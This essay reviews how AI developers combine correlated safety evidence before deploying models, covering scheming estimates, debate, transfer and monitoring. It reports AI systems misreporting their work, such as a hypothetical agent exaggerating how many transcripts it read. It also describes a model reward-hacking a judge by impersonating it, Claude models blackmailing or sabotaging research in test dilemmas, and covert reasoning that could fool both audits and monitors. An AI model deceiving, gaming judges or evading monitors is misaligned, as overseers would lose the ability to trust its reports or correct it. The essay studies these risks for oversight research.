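Before a company deploys a new AI system, somebody has to combine hundreds of separate results into one judgement of how safe it is. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, this is the overall safety assessment. It may be a formal safety case, a risk report, or the opinion of one person or one AI. For the company to go ahead, the estimated chance of scheming has to be low. The estimate also has to be calibrated so that, for example, about one in a hundred systems given a 1% risk is scheming.

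A mistake in a single study can make the overall safety estimate wrong. The estimate can also be badly wrong when every study is sound, if whoever combines the studies treats them as more independent than they are.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. The example has no numbers, but simple ones show how much relying on a shared theory can matter.

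Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each paper then reports a favourable result, which is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming:

$$1\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024}.$$

Odds of 1 to 1,024 are a probability of 1/1025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is false, a scheming agent would produce favourable results just as often as an agent that isn't scheming. The assessor has to compare how likely the ten results are in the two cases. If the theory is true, they are 1/1024 as likely from a scheming agent. If it is false, they are equally likely. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives

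$$0.9\times\frac{1}{1024}+0.1\times 1\approx 0.101.$$

The odds of scheming are therefore 0.101 to 1, and the probability is

$$\frac{0.101}{1+0.101}\approx 9\%.$$

That is about 90 times the first answer, although none of the papers contains a mistake. The assessor went wrong by multiplying ten numbers that all depended on the same theory.

After ten good results, the risk that the agent is scheming is about 9%. If the theory were true, a scheming agent would almost certainly have failed at least one of the ten tests, so the results are easier to explain if the theory is false. They therefore raise the chance that it is false from 10% to about 18%. In that case the papers are worthless and the risk is still 50%, and half of 18% is 9%. Using the original 10% instead would give about 5%, which is too low because it ignores the doubt that the results cast on the theory.

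More papers of the same kind hardly help.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

An eleventh favourable paper that doesn't rely on the theory would lower the risk from 9.2% to 4.8%, even if it were no stronger than the other ten. It would lower the risk more than another 990 papers that do rely on the theory. Agents that can write papers with little effort will tend to produce papers that rely on it, since they already have the methods and the code.

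### Where the correlation comes from

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to the agents, the reviewers and the research process. Agents that run on the same model share its training data, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers share biases too. Even otherwise unrelated researchers may use the same methods, assumptions and concepts.

A company can reduce the first kind of correlation by using models from different developers, but this does not reduce the correlation that comes from a shared theory. If ten unrelated models all accept the theory because it is standard in the field, the calculation above stays the same.

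Some correlations are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal workings. An assessor can miss others even after comparing every pair of papers. Suppose that either exactly one of three studies is wrong or all three are, and that these four possible combinations are equally likely. Each study then has a 50% chance of being wrong, and learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that any other single study is wrong. Every pair looks independent, but all three studies are wrong 25% of the time, twice as often as if the three were independent.

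Correlations can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training (gradient hacking). The assumption is harmless while no model can do this. If Agent N+1 learns how, all of those papers stop being good evidence at once, and an assessor who had successfully combined similar papers for years would have had no warning.

### Choosing a few key papers

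A few papers are easier to combine than many, and a single decisive experiment wouldn't need combining. A company could therefore ask an agent to pick the ten most important papers out of a thousand and have people study those closely. Bowkis and colleagues object that the company would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

Suppose 950 of the thousand papers are favourable and 50 report that the new system sometimes lies during very long tasks. The agent honestly believes that results from long tasks are too noisy to be useful, so it picks ten of the favourable papers. Reviewers could spend a month on these ten, find nothing wrong, and never learn about the 50 that report lying. Ten papers drawn at random would have included at least one of those 50 about 40% of the time.

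The reviewers could check the agent's selection by drawing their own random sample. But if the sample included an unfavourable paper, they would still have to decide whether results from long tasks are too noisy, which is the judgement they had hoped to leave to the agent. A second copy of the agent would probably agree with the first. A human expert could choose the ten papers instead, but would have to know all thousand well, and only ten were being chosen because nobody has time for that.

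### From a flawed metric to the next generation

A hidden flaw in a metric that agents designed can affect not only the research that relies on it, but also the safety verdict and then the work of the next generation of agents.

Suppose Agent N bases an honesty score on 5,000 factual questions, because factual answers are easy to check. None of the questions is about the model's own work. Human reviewers think the score looks sensible and approve it.

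Agents then spend months finding training methods that raise the score. The model's rate of lying on factual questions falls from 10% to 0.5%, but it still lies in 20% of its reports on its own work, because nothing in the new training discourages that. Other teams can rerun every experiment and get the same results.

The overall assessment of Agent N+1 cites 200 of these studies as evidence of honesty. Its conclusion that Agent N+1 is not scheming may be correct. But the assessors must also estimate how well people can judge Agent N+1's own research, which depends heavily on whether Agent N+1 reports that research honestly. They have almost no evidence about this, though they believe the 200 studies provide strong evidence.

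The company deploys Agent N+1, which starts studying Agent N+2. Agent N+1 exaggerates in a fifth of its reports, for example by claiming it read 3,000 transcripts when it read 300. Some of the exaggerated reports go into the assessment of Agent N+2. Anyone who later finds this assessment wrong will have to trace the problem back through two generations of agents to a choice of questions that people approved.

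A rough calculation shows how such flaws could accumulate. Let $b_N$ be the chance that the assessment of Agent N contains a serious flaw. Suppose a sound assessment has a 5% chance of being followed by a flawed one, and a flawed assessment has an 80% chance of passing its flaw on. Then

$$b_{N+1}=0.05\,(1-b_N)+0.8\,b_N.$$

If the first assessment has a 5% chance of a flaw, the fifth has a 15% chance, and the figure eventually levels off at 20%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that most flaws pass from one assessment to the next. The real share could be much lower, because each new agent should be a better researcher than the last and may find mistakes its predecessors missed. If only 20% of flaws pass on, the chance levels off at about 6%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether new agents re-examine the old metrics or simply use them.

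### How companies combine evidence now

Companies already apply conclusions about one model to later ones. Anthropic (2025) designed its pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 so that the analysis could also apply to similar later models. It found that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 5 partly on its earlier judgment that Fable 5, which was at least as capable overall, posed very low alignment risk. This is reasonable when the two models are alike, but any mistake about the earlier model then affects the verdict on the later one too.

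Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, shows in more detail how a company reaches a verdict. Anthropic first asks whether the model would attempt something harmful, such as secretly undermining safety research, and then whether the attempt would succeed. It draws on several sources of evidence that it calls "often independent". For each of six routes to harm, it rates the reasons for reassurance as weak or moderate. Its overall verdict, given in words, is that the risk is very low but higher than for previous models.

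Both halves of the argument use tests of Mythos Preview's ability to act covertly, for example by keeping a secret or reasoning without writing it down. If the model were much better at this than the tests showed, it could fool both the people who audited its behaviour and the systems that monitor it. Suppose the audit and the monitoring each have a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If the two checks were independent, they would both miss it 1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can hide well enough to defeat both, they will both miss it at least 5% of the time.

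Anthropic also argues from experience with earlier models. It believes that models up to Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide a coherent harmful goal, so such a goal would have left signs. Nobody saw any, which suggests that Anthropic's way of developing models tends not to produce them. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step up in capability.

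Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe engineers who want to show that a tool for judging test results of ordinary software is reliable. Their evidence is that the tool worked well on the previous version of the system, but that doesn't show how it handles requirements that have changed since. Similarly, a good record with models that couldn't hide their aims is weak evidence of reliability with a model that can.

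Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument into eight main claims. One is that undiscovered severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion to the extent that they don't all fail for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, which could weaken several of the four lines at once.

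### What the reports take from AI systems

In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not trust Claude without human review or other checks in any critical part of its research and development. But AI systems were already producing much of the evidence. A version of Claude reviewed proposed changes to the company's code. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview hid or lied about its rule-breaking in fewer than 0.0002% of its responses. That figure came from an automated monitoring system, so it leaves out anything the system missed. The company expected its monitoring to work less well for research tasks such as suggesting hypotheses and interpreting results.

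The April assessment also excluded harm from "honest mistakes". That makes sense in a report about misaligned behaviour, but it means a verdict of very low risk does not cover the chance that well-meaning agents have misled the people who wrote the report.

By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into production, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may well find mistakes that people missed, but Claude is also one of the systems being assessed, and its review is least likely to catch errors that Claude models share.

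A search for security incidents shows how much can depend on AI work. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent had searched for the transcripts to examine and missed some. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

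Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, which would have taken a person more than 70 years of full-time work at one minute each. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is a useful test, but a scan that misses a third of incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time. The four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the scan would find a different kind of incident.

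The January incident bears on Anthropic's February verdict that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed with the verdict but found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident involved an early version in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about the released model in public use. Still, "no incidents" can only mean that nobody has found any, and the January incident took seven months to find.

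The evidence eventually changed the verdict. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it added new tests. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the alignment risk as low rather than very low, because the incidents had made the company less certain. Correcting a verdict after such incidents would be too late if the undetected problem were a catastrophe.

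Outside reviewers can catch problems in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the verdict. METR looked at a different part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that catastrophic risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. (That is not the same as finding that the risk was high.)

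Outsiders have a harder time catching problems in the evidence itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review of the August report as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Even careful reviewers in this position depend on the same account of the evidence as the company, so both can easily make the same mistakes.

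### What Bayesian networks can and cannot repair

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that engineers who write safety cases may have useful techniques for handling correlated evidence. They mention one, the Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram of claims with arrows showing which claims affect which others. Each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it.

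In the ten-paper example, the network would have one circle for "Agent N+1 is scheming", another for "the theory is true" and ten for the papers' results. Arrows would run from the first two circles to each of the ten. Software could then calculate the 9%, and the assessor could try different values for the chance that the theory is false.

| Chance that the theory is false | Chance of scheming after ten favourable papers |
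|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 23% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the theory rather than the details of the papers, so a company should spend its next month testing the theory.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend networks mainly for "what if" experiments. In their example, engineers write a program and a tool for judging its test results from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both may be wrong in the same way, and the program will then pass its tests. Adding a check on the specification's quality to the network lowers the calculated chance of accepting a faulty program. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in the example were "plucked from the air", but argue that the relationships between the claims matter more than the exact values.

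However, somebody has to draw the network. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no automatic way to derive one from a safety argument, because the argument doesn't record the dependencies. If the assessor never thinks of the shared theory, the network will have no circle for it, and the software will report 0.1%.

An assessor can make a general allowance for unknown problems. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method with a setting called leakage, which can represent the chance that a conclusion is false even if everything that supports it is true. A leakage of 9% would keep the calculated risk at or above 9% however many papers the agents wrote. But nobody can look up the right value, and a company that wants to deploy its system has an incentive to choose a small one.

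Another cautious approach is to assume the worst about correlation. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program is free of some fault, and a separate analysis of its code gives 90%. If the two are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a combined confidence of 99.5%. If the code analysis covers only concerns that testing has already covered, the confidence stays at 95%. Applied to the ten papers, this approach would treat them as one paper and leave the risk at 33%. That risk is too high to justify deployment, so assessors need some reason to believe that their studies are at least partly independent.

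Being confident in a whole safety case requires much higher confidence in each part, even if errors in the parts are uncorrelated. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small piece of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole piece, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, since $0.993^7\approx0.95$. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such confidence where the parts involve judgements about the future. They propose using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of similar models can also make the same mistake every time.

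The methods have a mixed record as well. Rushby (2017) describes a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety case, some of them based on Bayesian networks. They changed the inventors' own examples and got implausible results from all 12. Rushby thinks this happened because these methods treat a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their newer method avoids the problem, partly because they check the logic separately before calculating anything.

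As the evidence grows, companies will probably want agents to draw the networks too. A thousand papers form almost 500,000 pairs that might be correlated, far too many for people to consider one by one. An agent could go through them all and would find many connections that a person would miss. But if it takes the shared theory for granted, as the agents that wrote the papers did, it will leave out the most important circle, which represents that theory.

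## Extending checks to work that has no score

An agent that takes a theory for granted won't point out that its work depends on it, so somebody else has to notice. People would notice more often if they could better judge the agents' work, and researchers have proposed several ways to help them. Most try to replace a question that nobody can check with checkable ones.

### Splitting a question into easier ones

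Auditors can check a company's accounts without understanding the whole business, by comparing individual payments with invoices and adding up the figures. Many methods of scalable oversight use the same idea. An AI system splits a hard question into smaller ones, people (or models trained to imitate them) answer the smaller ones, and a rule combines the answers into a verdict.

This works for accounts because each payment is easy to check and addition is the right way to combine them. The parts of a safety assessment are harder to check and harder to combine. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault. Deciding how much the experiment reveals about Agent N+1 is only a small part of the assessment, but experts could easily disagree about it, and a wrong answer could make the verdict wrong. Splitting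 the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Carlsmith doubts that splitting a task into smaller parts can replace expertise. Even a giant team of average online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new string theory research, however small the parts. But the first automated alignment researchers only have to match top human experts, and Carlsmith expects their work to be much easier to judge than superhuman work.

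Checking every part can also miss a fault in the whole. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for shortcuts that reach the right answer to a science problem. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step of such a solution can be correct. One program looked for errors in individual steps, and only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were shortcuts. AI judges that looked for shortcuts directly tended to miss them on problems beyond their ability. An alignment agent could similarly run a flawless experiment that doesn't answer the company's question.

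### Debate between models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to find every mistake, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

A dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument. Suppose it splits its case into 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is false but not which step to attack. If the opponent picks one at random, it will almost certainly pick a sound step and lose.

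*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent only has to give each step of an argument a probability. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and the opponent gives each one 99.9%, its estimates imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument is right ($0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$), so it can express doubt without finding the flaw. The first debater must then pick a step and claim that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

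But the 37% figure may be badly wrong if the steps are not independent. Depending on how the errors are related, the same 1,000 estimates allow any probability from 0% to 99.9% that the whole argument is correct. Bowkis and colleagues make this general objection to using existing methods for safety assessments, because those assessments rest on many uncertain findings that share assumptions.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes using debate to train models. The rules must make honesty the best strategy for both debaters, and debaters with realistic computing power must be able to learn that strategy. Recent experiments have tested parts of this approach with human and AI judges.

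Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose correctly 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Accuracy did not improve in a control condition where a single model argued for one answer. With several judges and weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

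Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrected people's beliefs about related questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain the change. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

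Human judges are also open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used tricks such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, since Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But it could be larger if training teaches debaters better tricks.

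The best evidence on training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the right answers. Trained on these judgements, the stronger model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model criticised each solution before the judge decided, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

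| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with right answers. The gain was only two points, but accuracy with the critic also held steady, whereas accuracy with the judge alone fell after its peak. That drop matters because a developer without right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

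However, in early experiments the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which may be enough to point out a mistake in algebra but not to explain why ten papers depend on a doubtful theory. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. It improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so convincing the judge was evidently harder than knowing the truth.

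A full debate may not be necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic. A critic helped the judge in three pairs, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers, and a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge often summarised the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result is plausible, and it suggests that a critic would do little about honest errors it shares with the author.

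None of these experiments tested the fuzzy questions that alignment researchers most need to answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that a weak judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning when there is no mathematics to check.

### Training on checkable work and relying on transfer

Another approach is to train agents on tasks that people can score and hope they become good at tasks that people can't score. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns to design a good new one. Carlsmith suggests checking for transfer in stages. If people can judge physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Success would be some evidence that training on level 2 will help with level 3.

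Research on models' conduct shows that transfer can be hard to predict. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude models that blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
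| The same dilemmas, with better explanations of Claude's choices | About 3% |
| About three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice was much less like the test than the other material, but it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave better results on a separate audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in audits that covered other situations, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

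Kutasov and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had another way to measure misbehaviour. Developers have no such second measure for hard research judgements. The quality of the advice also mattered. Misbehaviour was about 1% when Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and 19% when it did not. No comparable document states which alignment experiments are worth running.

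Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems did not substantially change its scores on realistic tests. Anthropic got better results from documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, perhaps because it used different models and material. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that even Anthropic's alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

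These studies are about how models behave, not how well they judge research. A model could be honest and well-meaning in every situation and still misjudge what an experiment shows. Developers would need separate evidence that research judgement transfers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't measure this transfer directly unless they can already judge the work they care about.

### Judging how the work was done

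Someone who can't judge a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and contrasts it with evaluating the output itself. People use both. For example, a detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this is good evidence only if the suspect seems unable to invent such a story, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

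For AI research, the process includes the agent's training, its behaviour on earlier tasks, the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote down. These records can expose many honest mistakes. For example, a log may show that an agent opened far fewer transcripts than it reported. The reasoning may show that the agent noticed an odd result and decided to leave it out.

A record of an agent's reasoning contains only what the agent wrote down. If the agent never noticed that it was making a choice, a reviewer who reads every word may find nothing suspicious.

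Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Anthropic's interpretability team is working on methods that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. These methods might reveal that a model represented a situation as a test or a claim as false. They seem less likely to help when the model represents a false claim as true, because its activations then contain no correct answer to find. To discover that kind of error, researchers need evidence about the world as well as about the model.

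### Turning a vague concern into a definition or an experiment

People can check a proof or an experiment much more easily than an argument, so it would help to restate more alignment questions in forms that a proof or an experiment can address. This means turning a vague concern, such as "the model might behave well only because it is being watched", into a definition that researchers can use in a theorem or a test.

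To test whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching, an agent might propose measuring how much more often the model breaks rules when its instructions say that nobody is monitoring it. Researchers could measure this precisely and repeat the experiment. But a model might ignore that statement and infer from other clues whether anyone is watching. It could then score zero and still have the fault. A proof checker cannot detect that the definition leaves this case out, so somebody has to notice it.

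Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers this step the main bottleneck for alignment research. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether a model's "persona" is a cluster in its activations, a hidden variable that explains its behaviour, or a state it tends to return to. Each definition would lead to different experiments. In March, Africa thought AI could suggest 20 definitions but could not replace the human judgement needed to choose one, and expected this to change little within 18 months. Models have since become far better at proving theorems, which makes a good definition more valuable but doesn't make it easier to recognise.

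Some questions become testable because AI advances. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now run experiments on deceptive alignment and scalable oversight, which they once could only discuss. Researchers can also create artificial questions with known answers. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then testing whether people who missed the mistakes can find them with AI help. Another idea is to ask agents to forecast the future of a simple simulated civilisation, then run the simulation to check their forecasts.

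An agent that forecasts a simulated society well may forecast a real one badly. The experiment is still useful, because an oversight method that fails even in a simulation probably shouldn't be used to decide whether to deploy a new model.

### Trying agents on finished research

Finished research projects offer more realistic questions. Suppose a team spent six months trying to find out why a model had become less honest, and published its answer after an agent's training cutoff. Researchers could give the agent the team's notes and code from the second month, let it continue the project, and compare its conclusion with the published one. Bowkis and colleagues propose tests like this, with human researchers doing the same task for comparison.

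The method could also test oversight. Carlsmith describes a version in which physicists who don't know string theory use AI systems to try to reproduce recent results in it. The physicists judge answers that string theorists already know to be right or wrong. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest tasks that only experts can judge. If an oversight method helps non-experts reach the experts' answers, it might also help experts judge work beyond their own ability.

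Such tests need many finished projects. An agent that picked the right next experiment in 35 of 50 cases would score 70%, but its true success rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 83%. Testing older models would help, because more research has finished since their training data ended, but their results may not predict well how newer models perform.

A good idea that the original team didn't try is also hard to score, because nobody knows what the result would be until somebody runs the experiment. An agent could therefore lose marks for having better judgement than the team. Finished projects are also mostly about questions that somebody managed to answer, so an agent could do well on them and badly on questions that people have tried and failed to answer.

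For safety assessments, Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing agents on sets of related events. An agent might estimate the chance that each of five construction projects will be late, and the chance that all five will be. If the projects share a supplier, the estimate for all five should be much higher than the product of the individual estimates. This lets agents practice combining correlated evidence on questions with checkable answers, but it doesn't test whether an agent would notice a theory that a whole field takes for granted.

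### Compressing a thousand papers

Reviewers might do better reading ten good papers than a thousand. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent write a few new papers that capture what the others found, rather than choose ten existing ones. They call the result a compactification. A separate agent reads only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. Better predictions mean a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

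Bowkis and colleagues present this as an idea for future research and have no results yet. The idea is attractive because people would have time to read the new papers closely, the score wouldn't depend on how persuasive the papers were, and an assessor would have fewer findings to combine.

A good score may hide a rare but important result. In the earlier example, 50 of the thousand papers reported that the model lies during long tasks. A summary that calls the model honest would still let its reader predict 95% of the conclusions. Scoring those 50 papers separately from the rest and averaging the two scores would fix this, because the same summary would then get 50%. But someone would have to know beforehand to group the papers on long tasks separately.

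The reader could also be too similar to the writer. Two copies of a model might both assume a theory that the summary never states, so the reader could predict the conclusions when a person who didn't share the assumption could not. Testing the summary on a different model, and sometimes on people, would help. Even then, the score would measure how well the summary matches the original papers, not whether the papers are right.

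### What to automate first

Each of these methods needs a lot of testing, and agents could do much of it. Carlsmith would therefore focus on automating empirical research. If agents could do that as well as top experts, developers could have them run vast numbers of experiments on debate, transfer and transparency, then use the improved methods to judge conceptual work. Carlsmith doesn't want conceptual research to wait, and thinks people could do most of the conceptual work needed to build the first automated researchers. This plan isn't circular, since developers could similarly build an AI physicist without doing much physics themselves.

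*Automation collapse*, an essay on plans of this kind, argues that they save less human work than they seem to. Suppose agents invent a new training method and people judge it only by testing the models it produces. People still have to explain why their tests would catch an unsafe model, and that explanation needs as much scrutiny as it would if people had designed the method. If they rely on the agents' own explanation, they are again judging arguments. The essay accepts that automation could still make research much faster, but objects to the idea that good test results can replace the safety argument.

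Leike's approach in *Alignment is not solved* is more gradual. Leike expects people to understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because alignment research is their field, and to improve their safeguards as the agents improve. Where agents lack taste, they can try many ideas, including bad ones, and people can filter the results. The agents can also repeat the most interesting experiments many times, or learn from examples of good taste.

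Leike considers training strong models with weak supervision one of the measurable areas. Progress there could help with fuzzier problems, because the aim is to get good work from a model whose supervisor makes mistakes. But repeating an experiment mainly catches random errors, and filtering a million ideas works only if someone can recognise the good ones.

Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies to both plans. An agent may do well on every task people can check, but people can't confirm that its skill transfers to a hard judgement unless they can evaluate that judgement. Even if the skill does transfer, they still need a way to combine correlated findings. Carlsmith would answer this by studying how skills transfer from easy tasks to harder ones that people can still check, then extending the pattern to tasks they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues agree that a good enough theory of generalisation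 would remove the need to evaluate the final task directly, so the disagreement is partly about whether such a theory will exist in time. A steady trend across checkable tasks would be evidence that skill transfers, but the evidence would be weaker for a judgement that differs from those tasks in kind as well as difficulty.

Another question is whether alignment research is harder to automate than capabilities research. One critic of Carlsmith's essay argued that people can often check an agent's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but can't easily confirm its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that such problems affect capabilities research and other sciences too, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. The critic largely agreed, and expected an agent that is bad at conceptual work to be bad at ordinary science as well.

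But Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, and thinks some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate because it is conceptual. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it might not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety assessment. Companies might also automate capabilities research long before biology or physics, so general solutions for hard-to-check science could arrive too late. Or they might train models on tasks with clear scores until the models become good at everything else too, but by then the models could be much more dangerous.

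The two sides' near-term plans overlap a good deal. Most of the studies Bowkis and colleagues propose are experiments, and automated empirical researchers could run many of them. Both views are also compatible with Africa's advice to spend less on people who implement experiments and more on people who are good at choosing them. It is harder to decide what a company should do if its agents have become very good at experiments but no method of judging their conceptual work has passed a convincing test. It could keep people in charge of those judgements and accept slower progress, or let the agents make them because they have done so well at experiments.
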